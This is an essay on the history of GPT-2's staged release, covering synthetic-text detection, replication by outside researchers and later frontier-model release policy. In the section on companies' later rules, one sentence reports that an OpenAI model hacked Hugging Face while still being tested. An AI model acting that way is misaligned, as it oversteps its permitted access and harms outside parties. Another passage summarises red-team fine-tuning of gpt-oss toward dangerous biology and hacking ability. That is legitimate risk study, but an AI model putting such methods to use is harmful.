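| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |

Raising the detector's accuracy from 95% to 99.9% barely changes the number of synthetic posts it catches; almost all of the benefit comes from fewer false positives. A site could get much of the same benefit from a weaker detector by acting only on the posts rated most likely to be synthetic, though it would miss more synthetic text. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the site does with flagged posts. A false positive matters little if the post only goes to a moderator, but it matters much more if the post is deleted or a student is accused of cheating.

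### CTEC's argument for a weak detector

CTEC, the Middlebury group that had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts, ran the fine-tuned models' output through GROVER's public detector, which had not been trained on any of it. Zellers and his colleagues had reported 92% accuracy on text from GROVER models. The detector missed almost all of CTEC's generated text, though it nearly always identified human text correctly.

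CTEC argued that this was still useful. If a detector almost never flags human text, even one or two flags per hundred posts give investigators reason to suspect a whole network of accounts, even if they can't classify any single post with confidence. For example, a detector that catches 2% of synthetic text and wrongly flags 0.1% of human text would flag about 20 of a network's 1,000 posts if a machine wrote them all, and about one if people did.

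The argument is sound, but it depends on a very low false positive rate. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human text, 1,000 human texts will produce about ten flags, the same number as 1,000 synthetic texts from a network whose output it catches 1% of the time. CTEC called its sample small. To be confident that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester would have to run it on about 3,000 human texts without a single error. False positives may also cluster, because a person who writes in stock phrases could trigger the detector repeatedly, and members of a political movement often share stock phrases.

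Investigators also have to know which posts belong to one network before they can count flags. This requires metadata, which is information about a post other than its text, such as when it appeared, how quickly somebody typed it and how many accounts share an internet address. Solaiman and colleagues thought metadata would remain central however good detectors became, because if a model ever reproduced the patterns of human writing perfectly, the text alone would contain nothing to detect.

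### Detection since 2019

OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew, and for ordinary readers it soon did. When OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 in 2020, people correctly told its news articles from human ones 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Other researchers then trained their readers, but accuracy reached only about 55%. People with a lot of practice have since done much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer reported in 2025 that five people who often used chatbots for writing misjudged only one of 300 articles when they decided by majority vote. Chatbots may be easier to recognize than GPT-2 because their developers train them to write in a particular style, whereas GPT-2 imitated text from the web.

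In January 2023 OpenAI released a new classifier that recognized only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. On the imaginary site above, it would have caught 2,600 synthetic posts and wrongly flagged 89,100 human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Commercial detectors have since done far better. In a 2025 comparison, Jabarian and Imas found that the best one had error rates close to zero on both human and AI text. So the forecast that larger models would defeat detectors has not simply come true, at least for unedited text from well-known chatbots. People who want to avoid detection can still rewrite the text or use a model the detector wasn't trained on.

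A model's operator can also watermark its text by nudging the choice of words into a pattern that readers don't notice but a program with the right key can find. Google built such a watermark, SynthID, into its Gemini chatbot. Watermark detection can have very few false positives, but editing or translation can weaken the pattern, and short texts have little room for one. Watermarks also depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, so a law requiring them does little about private copies of models with open weights, such as GPT-2.

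The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text so that machines can recognize it, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. These rules will mostly affect companies and people who have little wish to hide their use of AI. For identifying the others, the 2019 report's advice about metadata has proved more useful than its concerns about model size. The Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026, for instance, were discovered through the operators' ChatGPT accounts.

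## The staged release as a test of publication norms and coordination between labs

A developer that withholds a model needs outside researchers to study it, since otherwise the developer is the only judge of its own product. It also needs rivals who could build the same model to withhold theirs. In 2019 OpenAI had a contract for the researchers, but it could influence the rivals only by talking to them.

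### The agreement with four universities

OpenAI gave four institutions access to the full model before releasing it publicly. Cornell studied credibility, the Middlebury Institute studied extremism, and the University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, and whether a detector built for one language model also worked on another.

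The standard agreement limited partners to approved uses and required updates every four weeks. It also gave OpenAI thirty days to review each manuscript, which it could block only on safety grounds. That limit protected partners less if a result was both embarrassing to OpenAI and dangerous. If a partner had found an easy way to make GPT-2 far more useful to scammers, the paper would have been a strong argument against release, but it would also have given OpenAI a real safety reason to object to publication.

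The review period could also have delayed unfavorable findings until after OpenAI had decided whether to release the full model. Kreps and McCain finished their last survey on 17 October. If they had written it up separately that day, the thirty-day review would have run until 16 November, eleven days after OpenAI released the model. They instead published in OpenAI's own report, and there is no sign that OpenAI blocked anyone's results.

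The rule on approved uses probably limited the partners' independence more, because it let OpenAI choose the research questions. All four projects studied what GPT-2 could do or how people might recognize its output. None examined whether withholding the model was achieving anything, and the people best placed to answer that question were those building copies of the model outside the partnership.

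### Who held back and who published

Several developers followed OpenAI's example. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first kept the larger versions of their GROVER model private. Hugging Face built a chatbot on GPT-2 and decided against releasing its large version. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched the public versions of GROVER and GPT-2. For at least a few months, the size of OpenAI's latest release was a rough limit for some other groups.

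OpenAI spoke with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. These conversations were awkward because they involved proprietary systems, and OpenAI often did not know whom to contact or what procedure to follow. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they mostly could not find out how far replications had progressed.

The best-documented case is Connor Leahy's. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described training a model the size of the full GPT-2 in about a week on computers that Google lent him for free. He had spent around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and had never used this type of model before. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

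Leahy then talked for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI, which reassured him about the company but did not change his mind. He changed it after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy wrote that he still stood by most of his arguments about GPT-2. But he argued that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns. If they mocked or overrode anyone who delayed a release, developers would compete to take fewer precautions.

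Leahy gave up less by withholding his model than it first appeared, because the copy was poor. In an *Addendum*, he compared the two models using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On a test called LAMBADA, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. He doubted that his model was as dangerous at generating text as even the smallest GPT-2, though he thought others could use it as a shortcut to a better one. OpenAI later cited Leahy's model as evidence that people could replicate GPT-2, but given these scores, it shows only that a student could get the computing power and train a model of the same size.

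Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, provided much better evidence, although neither had worked on language models before. With colleagues, they adapted GROVER's code, rebuilt OpenAI's collection of web pages from Reddit links, and trained a model using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing from Google. *OpenGPT-2* reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. The team published the weights within nine days of OpenAI's August release, arguing that many others could do the same and that researchers needed large models to detect synthetic text.

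This removed much of the protection that OpenAI got from withholding its own 1.5B model between late August and November. It was also to be expected, since any single group could undo everyone else's restraint. If five groups can each publish a model and each has an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, whoever is most optimistic about the results tends to decide for everybody.

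Better communication might have helped in the Brown case. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and failed, but after Leahy publicly threatened to release his model, he got an hour with two of the developers, Radford and Wu, and with Clark. Shlegeris later confirmed that he wouldn't have spoken to Leahy if the plan had been private. Researchers could reasonably have concluded that threatening to release a model got a better response than sending an email.

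In 2020 Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and published open models in the style of GPT-3, so he had not come to oppose release in general.

### Three recommendations and their fate

Based on this experience, Solaiman and colleagues recommended developing frameworks for weighing the benefits and harms of a release, infrastructure for outsiders to help analyse risks, and communication channels between organisations.

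OpenAI's report called for frameworks because it was hard to compare benefits and harms before a release. Nobody could say, for instance, how much extra spam would outweigh a useful tool for programmers. OpenAI had already begun working on the problem with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. In 2021 the Partnership published six recommendations, urging researchers and their managers to consider the consequences of their work earlier and asking conferences to consider them in peer review. This was sensible advice about papers, but it didn't give developers a rule for deciding whether to publish a particular model.

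Solaiman, by then at Hugging Face, offered a more useful vocabulary in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Her scale has six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's website, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Developers can use it to see their options besides publishing or withholding the weights, and which controls they lose at each level. It does not define how dangerous a model must be to belong at a given level.

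Companies have since written their own rules for that. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear engineering, although OpenAI calls this standard aspirational. In November the company described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and it now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

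These reviews start much earlier in a model's development than the 2019 debate did. GPT-2 could do harm only if a person used its text, so the decision whether to publish the model was the natural point of control. A model that can act on a computer may do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI learned when one of its models hacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI wrote these rules for itself, and the 2019 recommendation was for frameworks that drew on many disciplines and the wider public.

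OpenAI's arrangements for outside analysis had problems of scale, security and fairness. OpenAI negotiated each agreement separately, which would take too long with hundreds of researchers. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting people once and then letting them use several models on the same terms, as is done for some genetics databases. More partners would also make a leak more likely. If each partner has an independent 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with four partners and 87% with 200. If companies shared their models with only a few researchers, others without expensive computers would fall behind, and commercial conflicts of interest could influence who was chosen.

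Hosted access, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-3 in 2020, eased the first two problems because researchers could test a model without receiving its weights. Sharing the weights remained risky. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied, and someone posted the weights on 4chan about a week later. Governments have also set up institutes to test models, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before release. The institute therefore doesn't have to negotiate access to each model separately, but the arrangement does little for university researchers who have no such agreement, and the companies still decide what access to offer.

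Solaiman and colleagues asked for communication channels because organisations could not coordinate releases without knowing each other's plans. They accepted that companies had legitimate reasons to keep unpublished research private. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum gives large companies the contacts that OpenAI lacked in 2019, but it would not have put OpenAI in touch with Leahy, Gokaslan or Cohen, who were students.

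The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 has a wider membership. Its text starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the leaders of six countries signed it, along with executives of ten companies and several non-profits. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which had held back its own large model in 2019.

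The signatories promised to alert each other to serious incidents and to have outsiders test models "where appropriate". But they set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text was too weak. The incident alerts address a problem OpenAI had faced, which was not knowing what other groups were doing. But developers would still not learn from them that a rival was about to publish a model, because a planned release is not an incident.

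### Was the caution justified?

Researchers began arguing about the staged release as soon as OpenAI announced it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later described a split between machine learning researchers and people who worked on AI policy. Many of the machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and damaging the norm of openness that lets others verify a result. The policy group mostly welcomed an attempt to develop publication norms before they were needed, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

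OpenAI's choice of audience strengthened the charge that it was seeking publicity. Nolan (2025) recounted in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI gave selected news outlets a limited demonstration of a model that most researchers could not examine. That doesn't prove the fears were insincere, since a real concern can also be good publicity. The charge about openness is easier to assess. Gokaslan and Cohen could not find out exactly how OpenAI had filtered its training pages, so they could not reproduce the experiment precisely. Disclosing the filtering rules would have added little danger, and OpenAI could probably have shared more about them while still withholding the weights.

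By August the criticisms had become more specific. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release did little good because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped build GROVER and had staged its release, praised OpenAI's intentions but doubted that they warranted "all the fanfare".

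Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and a co-author of its report, accepted part of this criticism five years later. In issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly much later and with far better models. He also thought that the effects had so far been less significant than expected, and that the most disruptive use had been one OpenAI had not listed as malicious, producing low-grade text to make money online.

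Clark thought OpenAI had misjudged the timing because it imagined the wrong adversary. OpenAI had asked what an evil version of itself would do with GPT-2, but few organisations had comparable skill and resources. Misuse spread once people could use simple interfaces such as ChatGPT. He also regretted that OpenAI had run so few experiments. It had tested whether readers believed generated news, for example, but had offered no evidence that GPT-2 could impersonate a particular person.

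A strong objection to the nine-month delay is that it could directly prevent only harm that would have occurred during those months. If serious misuse was years away, OpenAI had little to prevent. Withholding the model for longer would not have solved this, because training was getting cheaper. Clark put the cost of training GPT-2 at up to $100,000 in 2019 and about $500 by 2024, when almost anyone could have afforded it.

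He also suspected that OpenAI had provoked people into replicating the model to prove it wrong, and that fewer copies would have appeared if OpenAI had published it. The Brown students' post supports him, since they gave the model's unavailability as their reason for building a copy. But publishing everything in February would still have given everyone the 1.5B model six months before the Brown version appeared. The delay may have increased the number of people who knew how to train such models, which could have mattered for the larger ones that followed.

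In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, a developer can prepare only by rehearsing, which means treating existing models "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. The company now expected gradual progress and preferred iterative deployment, in which a developer releases each system, watches how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one.

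The wording seems to have changed after publication. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version in which the caution was "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The current text reads "initially didn't release", a correction that matters because the earlier version left out the full release that followed.

Miles Brundage, another co-author of the 2019 report and later OpenAI's head of policy research, rejected this history. Nolan quoted him as calling the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He added that none of the caution was based on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

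The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage on whether OpenAI expected a sudden leap. OpenAI's February announcement justified the decision by listing ordinary misuses such as spam and fake news. His description of an incremental release fits the months from May onwards better than February, when OpenAI had no schedule for publishing the full model. OpenAI's account is right that the release was partly a rehearsal. Clark told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that people building AGI would need many historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. But a developer can rehearse for more dangerous models while expecting them to arrive gradually, so the rehearsal is not evidence that OpenAI expected a leap.

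Brundage and Clark disagreed about the burden of proof. Brundage feared that OpenAI was setting itself up to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it delayed a release. Clark concluded that strong claims about danger need strong evidence, and he worried about governments acquiring powers on the basis of speculative risks. Both concerns are reasonable, and which should prevail depends partly on whether the developer can reverse the decision. Since a company cannot recall published weights, it has reason to delay an open release on weaker evidence than it would need to delay a hosted one. That reason is weaker once someone else publishes an equivalent model, as the Brown students did.

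Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time, and he doubted that the changes between OpenAI's future systems would always be that small. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted safety documents before frontier training continued, which puts more of the burden on the developer, as Brundage had wanted.

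### gpt-oss and Claude Mythos Preview

When OpenAI next published the weights of a language model, in August 2025, it tested the worst case much more directly. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with web browsing for the biology tasks and a coding environment for the hacking challenges. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was also below the company's threshold for "High" capability in both fields. It was only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models.

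In 2019, CTEC's fine-tuned models could imitate extremist writing, but the researchers had no threshold for how much imitation would be too much and didn't compare the models with other available tools. The gpt-oss study had both a threshold and a comparison. In that study, OpenAI's researchers also played the adversary that Clark thought OpenAI had been wrong to imagine, a group as skilled as OpenAI. This is a sensible way to rule out danger, because weaker groups are unlikely to succeed where OpenAI's own staff failed. If the model had crossed the threshold, OpenAI would have learned little from the test about what ordinary criminals could do with it.

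Some of the weaknesses of 2019 remained. OpenAI tested its own product, and future attackers may have better training methods than it had in 2025. Comparing a release with existing open models also has the same flaw as the November 2019 comparison, because small increases can add up over successive releases. These increases now come from several companies.

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 looks more like OpenAI's announcement of February 2019. According to the security expert Schneier (2026), Anthropic kept the model from the general public because it judged the model too good at finding security flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix their own programs first.

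People asked whether the developer of Mythos was exaggerating, as they had with GPT-2, but the claims about Mythos were easier to check. A software owner can test whether a reported security flaw is real. OpenAI's fear that GPT-2 would flood the internet with fake news was harder to test because it depended on how millions of readers and propagandists would behave. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

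The delay also had a clearer use, because even a few months' head start can bring lasting protection. Once a company repairs a flaw, an attacker with the same model can no longer exploit it in the updated software. In 2019 researchers used the extra time to study detection, but their detectors worked poorly on new kinds of text, and no equivalent repair could stop people from believing a plausible story.

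In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This was also a staged release, but Anthropic varied who could use the model and for what, whereas OpenAI had varied the size of the model it released. Anthropic could do this because it kept the weights private.
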